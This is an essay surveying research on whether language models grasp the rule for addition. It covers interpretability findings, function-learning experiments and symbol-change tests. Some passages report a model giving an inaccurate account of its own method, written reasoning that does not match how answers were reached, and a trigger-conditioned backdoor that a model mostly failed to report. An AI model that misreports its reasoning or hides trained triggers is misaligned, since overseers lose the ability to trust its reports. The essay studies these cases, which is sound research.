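*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes something between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller models. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the company built a substitute for the model's neurons from components that each respond to a recognisable pattern, then traced which components contributed to an answer.

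When the model added 36 and 59, it used parallel paths. One estimated the sum's approximate size. Another used the last digits, and had in effect an entry for 6 and 9 that gives a sum ending in 5. Combining an estimate in the low nineties with a last digit of 5 gives 95. The last-digit components were also active in text that contained no written sum, such as when the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

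When asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Nothing the researchers traced matched this method. The model had presumably learned the explanation from text in which people explain addition, separately from learning to add.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) lists this study as evidence for structured mechanisms that handle digits separately, and Nikankin's and Deng's work as evidence for heuristics. It says there is still no unified account. The study of Claude could arguably go on either list, because a path that looks up last digits works for every pair of whole numbers, while an estimate of size is the sort of thing people mean by a heuristic.

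### One adder for numbers and months

Two other studies found more order in much the same models that Nikankin and colleagues examined. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98% right, respectively. Each model represented a number partly by its position along a line and partly by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination a helix, because a point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a spiral.

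The circles make it possible to add by rotation. On the circle of 10, each number is 36 degrees further round than the one before, so 68 is at 288 degrees (the position of 8) and 57 is at 252 degrees (the position of 7). The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of 5. On the circle of 100, the same method gives 25. The line is then needed to distinguish 25 from 125.

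To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the model's internal representation of that number with one calculated for the right number from a nine-term helix formula. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's own full representation of the right number. A formula of similar size made of ordinary powers of the number raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order did not work, so flexibility alone does not explain the helix formula's success.

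They also traced the stages of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads bring the two numbers together, neurons in the middle layers build the helix for the sum, and later neurons turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines the rotations, and they accept that the models may also use other methods. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which was the best of the three models at addition.

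GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, where numbers begin to have three digits. Kripke chose 57 arbitrarily as the point where his alternative rule departs from addition, whereas the change at 100 is a real feature of the model. Its answers need not change there, but a mechanism that researchers find below 100 may not be the one that produces the answers above it.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It also represents the months in a circle but, unlike Nanda and colleagues' network, does not go round that circle to get its answer. It uses the same method for days of the week and hours of the day, with circles based on ten rather than on seven, twelve or twenty-four.

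The researchers established this by copying parts of the model's internal state from one problem to another. When they copied the part that held the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. They also copied the result of the August question into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14 or 114. When they did this with all the months questions, it gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never a month. The extra 100 makes sense if the circles supply 14 and the months problem, which never needs a hundreds digit, supplies no information about it.

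Much of this adding takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer. When Feucht and colleagues set these to zero, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead zeroed the rest of the layer, it fell only to 86%. Nearly all the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28. The 28 neurons form groups that each handle one circle, and the outputs within a group add up to an arrow pointing at the right position.

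This is strong evidence that one mechanism serves several kinds of problem, including some that don't look like sums. It also separates errors in adding from errors in converting the total to a month, which the final answers alone would not show. When the model gave the wrong month for a question such as "what is twenty months after October?", it had often reached the correct total of 30 but failed to convert it. On questions the model had got wrong, copying its internal state into an ordinary sum produced the right total in 63% of trials.

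Feucht and colleagues studied one model and did not explain how it converts 14 to February. When they adjusted the circles directly to steer the model's answers, they had to make them ten times their normal size, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute. Most of the accuracy lost in the 86% result came from sums in which both numbers were large.

### When heuristics add up to a rule

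These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Feucht and colleagues found one neuron that is active for odd sums and another for even sums, and showed that removing both makes the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer. Nikankin and colleagues would call each neuron a heuristic. In the other description, the two neurons are the circle of 2, and every circle helps determine the same sum. The modular-addition network also needs several circles because none is enough alone, but hardly anyone would say that it has five heuristics and no rule.

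Whether a model has one rule seems to depend on whether its parts together fix an answer for every case, and whether a short description covers what each part does. The number of parts does not decide it. Someone who adds on paper uses 100 digit sums and a carrying step, and we don't deny that she has one rule. Nanda and colleagues could replace most of their network's neurons with formulas without losing accuracy. When Kantamneni and Tegmark did something similar with the most important neurons in GPT-J, they kept roughly 75% of the performance. The rest of the performance may come from exceptions and memorised sums, or from structure that nobody has yet described.

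If the last digit is always right, the two heuristic paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku together amount to a rule for addition wherever the estimate of the sum is less than 5 away from the true value. Only one number that close to the estimate has the right last digit, so the answer is always correct. For 36 + 59, any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95.

Estimating and carrying stop giving the same answers when the numbers get large enough. An estimate has to be within about 5% to give 95, but within about 0.05% to give 9,500, and for sums with a hundred digits it would need a precision that no real network has. Carrying has no such limit, because it works column by column. All three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models had difficulty with larger numbers, which is what we would expect from a method that relies on estimates, although other methods might produce the same difficulty.

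The model's typical mistakes would be hard to tell apart from a person's. If its estimate is a little too low, it gets the tens digit wrong and answers 115 for 68 + 57, as a person would after forgetting to carry. An examiner could distinguish the two causes by which sums go wrong. Forgetting to carry causes errors only in sums that need carrying, but a bad estimate can also cause errors in sums that don't, such as 61 + 52.

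A model may also use its orderly mechanism for some sums and something cruder for others. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the higher kinds of mechanism don't replace the lower ones, and that language models differ from people in exploiting many different mechanisms in parallel. They therefore think we should ask which mechanism performs a particular task, rather than whether language models understand in general. This advice is sound and has practical value, because a model's success on sums that its circuit handles is weak evidence that it will succeed on sums it answers in some other way.

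People also use more than one method for arithmetic. In the 1980s the psychologist Robert Siegler found that children use several strategies for simple addition, such as counting on their fingers and remembering the answer, and may switch between them on the same problem from one day to the next. But a person usually settles on one method for a given sum, while a network adds together the results of all its methods, even when those results differ. A person who remembers one answer and works out another can notice the conflict and check, whereas the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied output whichever answer has the most support.

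## Whether the possessor must be able to state and apply the rule

Someone who checks a remembered sum by working it out knows what the rule for addition requires and tests her answer against it, which is more than just giving answers that fit the rule. Most people who can do this can also say, at least roughly, how to add. But stating a rule and following it are different abilities, and a learner may have either one without the other.

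### The Tortoise and the wug

Lewis Carroll, who was a logician as well as the author of the *Alice* books, showed that accepting a rule is not the same as following it. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts two statements adapted from Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

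Achilles wants the Tortoise, who accepts premises A and B, to accept the conclusion, Z, that two sides of a triangle are equal. He says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this as statement C but still does not accept Z. Achilles replies that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this as statement D, and so on. Months later Achilles is still writing in his notebook, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps.

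A pupil in an arithmetic lesson could behave like Lewis Carroll's Tortoise. She agrees that she must carry 1 whenever a column makes ten or more, and that 8 and 7 make 15, but she does not carry. When her teacher says that anyone who agrees to both must carry, she agrees to that too and still does not carry. Everything she has accepted is true, so another true statement won't help her. She has to apply the rule. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* compares the Tortoise to a language model that makes a mistake in its written reasoning and, when someone tries to correct it, repeats the right statements without drawing the conclusion.

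Stating a rule can be useful, and Carroll's dialogue doesn't show otherwise. Most children learn to carry digits when adding partly because a teacher tells them how. But the teacher's words help only a pupil who can already act on instructions, and, as Ryle argued, that ability can't consist of more instructions.

Grammar is the opposite case. English speakers end *cats* with an *s* sound and *dogs* with a *z* sound, and they add a syllable in *buses*. The choice depends on the last sound of the word, but few speakers could explain how. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of an invented creature called a wug, and then a drawing of two. Most of the children said "wugs", with the right *z* sound, though they had never heard the word before and very probably no one had told them the rule. Berko also found that most of the children knew the plural *glasses* but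 could not give the plural of the invented word *tass*, so they had learned an instance before the part of the rule that covers it.

If having a rule required being able to state it, hardly anyone would have the rules of their own language, which seems implausible. A statement can still be good evidence of a rule, because a definition such as "subtract 1" covers every number, while any set of answers covers only finitely many cases. We would then need to check whether the learner's definition has anything to do with its answers.

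### From cases to a definition

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model could define a function after being trained only on its cases. They further trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on 19 simple functions of whole numbers, such as *x* − 1, *x* + 14 and the remainder after dividing by 2. Each function had a meaningless name of six random letters. A typical training example was a short piece of code that applied one of these functions to a number, and the model had to give the output. The numbers ran from −99 to 98, and each pairing of a function with a number appeared about 13 times. For eight of the functions, the training also included combinations, such as applying one function to the output of another, but no example defined a function.

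A table with 198 rows for each function would have been enough to answer the basic training examples. But when the researchers asked what a function computed, the models could write correct definitions for most of the simple ones. They defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define *x* + 5, for which they often gave *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3, as if they had learned that the function added a small number but could not state which. They also had trouble with two-step functions such as 3*x* + 2.

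The models might have seen many definitions and outputs of such easy functions in their original training, so Treutlein and colleagues trained models on functions with large constants. These models could define even *x* + 883. Models could also work out the input from an output, although they had been trained only in the other direction.

The researchers also tried putting up to 200 examples in the prompt, without any further training, and the model did worse overall. They conclude that the trained models probably learned the function during training rather than working it out from remembered examples when asked. This is plausible, though recalling examples from training may not be much like reading them in a prompt.

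Treutlein and colleagues trained models on a harder version in which the functions had no names. Each model learned a mixture of two functions and had to continue whichever one the prompt used. The models predicted the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly when asked to pick the two functions from a list. Like Berko's children, they could follow a rule much better than they could identify it.

GPT-3.5 could already explain subtraction and write it in code, so it is unclear how much the new training added. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) investigated this in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained a small add-on to one layer, and it pushed the model's internal numbers in nearly the same direction for any text, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Then, without changing the model's own weights, they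 used only inputs and outputs to train a single list of numbers that was added wherever a function's code name appeared. Adding it was often enough for the model to define the function too.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represented the function and that the added numbers steered it towards that representation. On this account, the examples taught the model which of its existing rules a new name stood for, much as a traveller who can add might work out from a few bills that a foreign word means "plus". This is much less than learning to add, but it is close to Kripke's question of which rule the adder means by "plus".

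The result also connects the model's definition of the function with its answers, because one change to the model affected both. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, described a method of adding that it had not used. A sceptic can still ask why the representation the model was steered towards counts as a representation of 3*x* + 2. Separate training runs also produced quite different sets of numbers for the same function, so there seems to be no single set that represents it.

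When Wang and colleagues trained add-ons to every layer of Gemma on the same cases, however, the model could hardly ever define the function. They also repeated an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in which models that had learned to choose risky options could report that they were inclined to take risks. In one version, Gemma learned to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. It followed this pattern almost perfectly in new examples but mostly failed to report that it had a trigger, though Betley's models had been better at reporting theirs.

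### When training supplies only the cases

Barman and colleagues tested whether models could apply a stated rule to its cases. For comparison, they trained several small and medium-sized models on sums alone, usually 50,000, and then tested them on slightly longer sums.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
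| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with extra number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column tags | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

If Llama-3.2-1B had made mistakes at a constant rate in each column, it should still have got about nine in ten of the slightly longer sums right. It got only one in a thousand right. Column tags helped, as did extra features that gave a model more direct information about each number's size and digits, but accuracy still fell steeply.

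The extra features also improved what the models represented. A probe could read the last digit of a sum from the internal state of the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B only 12.7% of the time, little better than guessing. With the features, it could do so 84.8% of the time, but this model also collapsed on longer sums. McLeish and colleagues' networks, which used similar column tags, generalised from 20-digit sums to 100-digit sums, so these collapses reflect how Barman and colleagues trained their models more than the limits of what transformers can learn.

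### When the prompt supplies the rule

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a list were positive. Some prompts also stated a procedure: assume that they are, go through the list from left to right, and change the answer on reaching a negative number. Stating the procedure improved accuracy on short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Small transformers that learned to write out the procedure step by step stayed accurate on longer lists than those that learned only the answers, but they also failed as the lists grew longer.

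A larger experiment used 214 pairs of word problems to test whether models could find a rule in one case and apply it to another. The two problems in each pair shared a formula. In one pair, the first problem was about someone who has 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The second was about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic pieces a day, holds back 89 and another 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The formula for both is (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, and the answer to the second is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

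Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, two open models from Alibaba, solved problems about equally well but differed considerably in how well they could extract and reuse a formula. When they solved the second problem of each pair directly, Qwen3-32B got 91.6% right and Qwen3-8B got 90.2%. When they had to write a formula for the first problem and use it to solve the second, Qwen3-32B got 86.9% right, but Qwen3-8B got only 72.0%.

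Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas and got the right answer from 181 of them. Its overall accuracy of 86.9% on 214 problems means 186 right answers, so five must have followed a wrong formula. When the researchers changed the second problem so that its largest number had 13 digits, the model got the right answer from only 90 of 191 correct formulas. Llama-3.1-70B still wrote more than 85% of the formulas correctly but got just 2.3% of the answers right. These models could state the rule for a problem without being able to apply it. But the difficulty was probably the long arithmetic, since Qwen3-32B, given the same labelled numbers, did hardly any better when it solved the problem directly (45.3%) than when it used its own formula (43.5%).

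In easier tests, whether writing the formula was harder than calculating the answer depended on the model. On 190 simple addition and subtraction problems, Qwen3-8B got 90.0% of the numerical answers right but only 64.7% of the formulas, which may be partly because the scoring accepted only one way of writing each formula. SmolLM2-360M, given five worked examples, did better on formulas (45.8%) than on numerical answers (20.0%).

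Llama-3.1-8B could state rules that it applied reliably only when asked for the result of each step. Barman and colleagues gave it procedures of one to five steps on numbers from 1 to 9. It did the individual calculations correctly 99.6% of the time. When it had to give only the final answer, it wrote the right algebraic expression 83.8% of the time but the right number only 27.5% of the time. When the prompt also asked for the result of each step, 97.2% of its numerical answers were right. The procedure and the weights were the same in both conditions, so the earlier failures look like failures of performance.

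### Right answers by another route

The most revealing test gave the models a complete rule for adding. The prompt defined four stores. *A* and *B* hold the two numbers, *C* holds the carry, and *O* holds the part of the answer completed so far. At each step, the model had to add the last digits of *A* and *B* and the carry, write the new digit at the front of *O*, update *C*, and remove the last digits of *A* and *B*. It then had to apply the same rule to the result, until *A* and *B* were both 0. For 95 + 17, the stores should change like this:

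| | *A* | *B* | *C* | *O* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 17 | 0 | empty |
| After one step | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After two steps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The final carry then goes in front, which gives 112. The models had to write out every stage before giving the answer.

Qwen3-32B answered 90% of five-digit sums correctly and 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B went from 82% to 0%. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many columns as a five-digit sum, so if Qwen3-32B made slips at a constant rate per column, it should get 0.90^7, or about 48%, of the long sums right. The observed 39% is not far below this, and with only 100 sums of each length, sampling error could explain the difference. If the model's true accuracy on short sums were 87%, the prediction would be 38%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the same calculation predicts 0.82^7, or about 25%, and a score of 0 out of 100 is far too low to be chance.

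Barman and colleagues also checked the steps that Qwen3-32B wrote down and found that it had carried out the rule correctly for only 24 of its 90 right answers to five-digit sums. We therefore can't conclude from the models' answers alone that Qwen3-32B followed the rule with occasional slips while Llama-3.1-70B lost it on longer sums. In one of the other 66 cases, Qwen3-32B had to add 55,900 and 40,560. It removed the last digits of both numbers correctly at every step but wrote 0 as each new digit of the answer. Its last line would have given 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

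This was typical. Across all lengths tested, Qwen3-32B removed digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time. But it got the carry right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same carry, and it got the new digit of the answer right only 14.2% of the time. Only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its written steps. Those 28 should include the 24 correct executions on five-digit sums, which leaves at most four among its 504 correct answers to longer sums.

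The comparison with a constant rate of slips therefore provides little evidence about the rule in the prompt, because Qwen3-32B hardly ever used that rule to get its answers. At most, it suggests that whatever method the model used goes wrong at a fairly steady rate. Stating the rule still seems to have helped in some other way. At 35 digits, the model got 39% right with the rule, 26% when it gave only the answer and 14% when it worked in its own way. Perhaps copying out the shrinking numbers helped it keep its place.

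*Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites a similar finding on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer how to transform a grid of colours. Models that produced the right grid often failed the intermediate steps that should have led to it. The paper concludes that a right grid is not evidence that the model applied a rule. This goes too far, because the model may have applied a different rule. A child told to use an unfamiliar method at school may add in her usual way and invent the working afterwards. Her teacher can fairly say that she did not follow the method, but not that she can't add. Qwen3-32B's answers likewise show that it failed to follow the rule in the prompt, but not whether it has a rule of its own.

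A teacher usually learns a good deal from a child's working, but according to the post on language models and arithmetic, a model's written reasoning is just more output and may not show how the model got its answer. Barman and colleagues measured an example of this, and found it again in 500 geometry questions that stated the rule to apply and asked for a yes or no. OLMo-2 32B, another open model, answered 57.4% correctly but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6%. By contrast, nearly all of Qwen3-32B's right answers came with sound derivations.

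These are all open models, much less capable than the strongest models of 2026. The researchers also switched off the mode in which Qwen3 models reason at length before answering. The results show that giving right answers and stating the rule do not always go together, but they do not show how often this happens in the strongest systems.

### Does the rule survive a change of symbols?

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* that a model which has the rule for addition should pass three tests. Its accuracy should never rise as numbers get longer. It should give the same answer to *A* + *B* and *B* + *A*. It should still be able to add when each digit is replaced by an arbitrary symbol, such as Y for 7. They tested 12 language models on sums of numbers up to about 18 quintillion.

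The models failed all three tests to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% of the ordinary sums right but only 7.5% of the sums in new symbols. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 98.9% to 16.1%. Many models did worse on numbers with four to six digits than on numbers with eight to ten. In about a fifth of the pairs tested, some models with 7 or 8 billion weights got a sum right with the numbers in one order but usually got it wrong when the order was reversed. The larger Qwen2.5-72B did this in only about 1.6% of pairs.

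Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not grasped the rule. The symbols test is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the model must translate the symbols, add, and translate the result back. Someone who adds fluently in ordinary digits may be very bad at adding in Roman numerals. If her rule is about numbers, the notation should not matter, but the rule she learned at school is a procedure for particular marks. Training also makes a large difference to how well models add with new symbols. On Yan and colleagues' measure of carrying, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 75.0% to 2.4% when the symbols changed, while the score of a Llama model of the same size trained to reason at length fell from 68.6% to 40.8%.

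They also tried stating the rules of addition in the prompt, along with examples. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's carrying score from 74.5% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the prompt. They take this as further evidence that models struggle to act on stated rules, but their results are more mixed, since one of the prompts slightly raised a Llama model's score. The scores are also somewhat uncertain because another language model judged whether the carrying was right.

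*AI-rithmetic* (2026) studied stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and offers a different explanation for the irregular effect of length. These models also got worse at adding as numbers grew longer, though not always steadily. They often misaligned the numbers, and this error tended to become more and less frequent at regular intervals as length increased, possibly because many models read several digits as one token. If so, a dip in accuracy at some lengths is partly a problem with reading the numbers, and we can't take it as evidence that the model has a separate method for each length.

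The other common mistake was in borderline columns, where the models sometimes carried when the digits added up to 9 or failed to carry when they added up to 10. The two common mistakes together accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and about nine in ten of the other two models' errors. The borderline mistakes mostly fitted a constant chance of error at each borderline column, rather than at every column, so a model's accuracy on a long sum depended on how many borderline columns the sum contained.

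A model that writes its answer from left to right must decide on each carry before it has worked out the later columns. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that language models handle this by looking one column ahead. That is enough for 147 + 291, where the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 13, so there is a carry and the answer begins with 4. It isn't enough when the next column is borderline. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units, and a model that looks only one column ahead can't tell whether the answer begins with 3 or 4.

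This shortcut is a definite procedure that gives the right answer in most cases. The models that use it can presumably also recite the schoolbook rule, since it appears in many texts, but their mistakes show that they don't follow that rule when they answer directly.

### Programs and proofs

Newer language models routinely write working programs, and some write mathematical proofs in formal languages that a computer can check. Writing an addition program amounts to stating the rule for addition. The models in *Connecting the Dots* did this on a small scale by giving many of their definitions as computer code.

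Some programs are better evidence than others that the model writing them possesses the rule. A model can write a program that consists only of "return *a* + *b*", which leaves the adding to the computer. A program that adds column by column contains the whole procedure, but the model may have seen many copies of it. It is harder to explain a program as recitation if the model has seen only examples of the rule, such as values of a function that computes *x* + 883 and has a meaningless name.

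A model's program can also distinguish addition from quus, whereas its answers always fit some version of quus as well as addition. A program for quus needs an extra line, and anyone can read the model's program and see that the line isn't there. That won't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but it is enough for an examiner who only wants to know which function the model has specified.

Carroll's point still applies, because a program does nothing until something runs it. If a computer runs the program, the model and the computer together can add numbers of any practical length, but it is less clear whether the model itself can. A model that only sends sums to a calculator seems no better placed than the people in Palermos's example, who have phone numbers on their SIM cards. Someone who writes a program contributes more, since she has to work out what the computer should do. But she might still be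 bad at carrying out the steps herself, as Qwen3-32B was with the rule in its prompt.

A general proof also gives a reason why the rule works in every case. To prove that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* for all whole numbers, one can show that it holds when *y* is 0, and that whenever it holds for one value of *y*, it holds for the next. The second step gives a reason that applies again at each stage, which is what Leibniz looked for in an endless series, so a few lines cover infinitely many pairs. A checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows.

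A learner could produce this proof and still fail to act on it. Some of the models that Yan and colleagues tested got a sum right with the numbers in one order and wrong with them reversed. One of these models could well write out the textbook proof that the order makes no difference. Much like the Tortoise, it would then have a general truth and a case of it but not the conclusion.

A model can't copy the proof of a new theorem from a textbook. If it produces a proof that checks out, it has given a general reason that nobody gave it, which is strong evidence that it grasps something beyond its cases. That evidence concerns the theorem, though, not how the model does sums. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* suggests that sceptics would be largely satisfied if researchers could explain, from a model's internal workings, why one such as GPT-4 can write working programs. So far,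 researchers have mostly traced circuits for much simpler tasks.

A useful experiment would compare a model's statement of a rule with its answers. The model could add two 40-digit numbers directly, then run an addition program it had written on the same numbers. If the results differed, a person who used addition as a rule would reject the direct answer and look for the mistake. If a model regularly did the same, and kept to the program's result when a user objected, it would be using the program as the standard for its answers. If it repeated the latest result, or whichever one the user preferred, it would have a correct statement of the rule but a separate way of answering.
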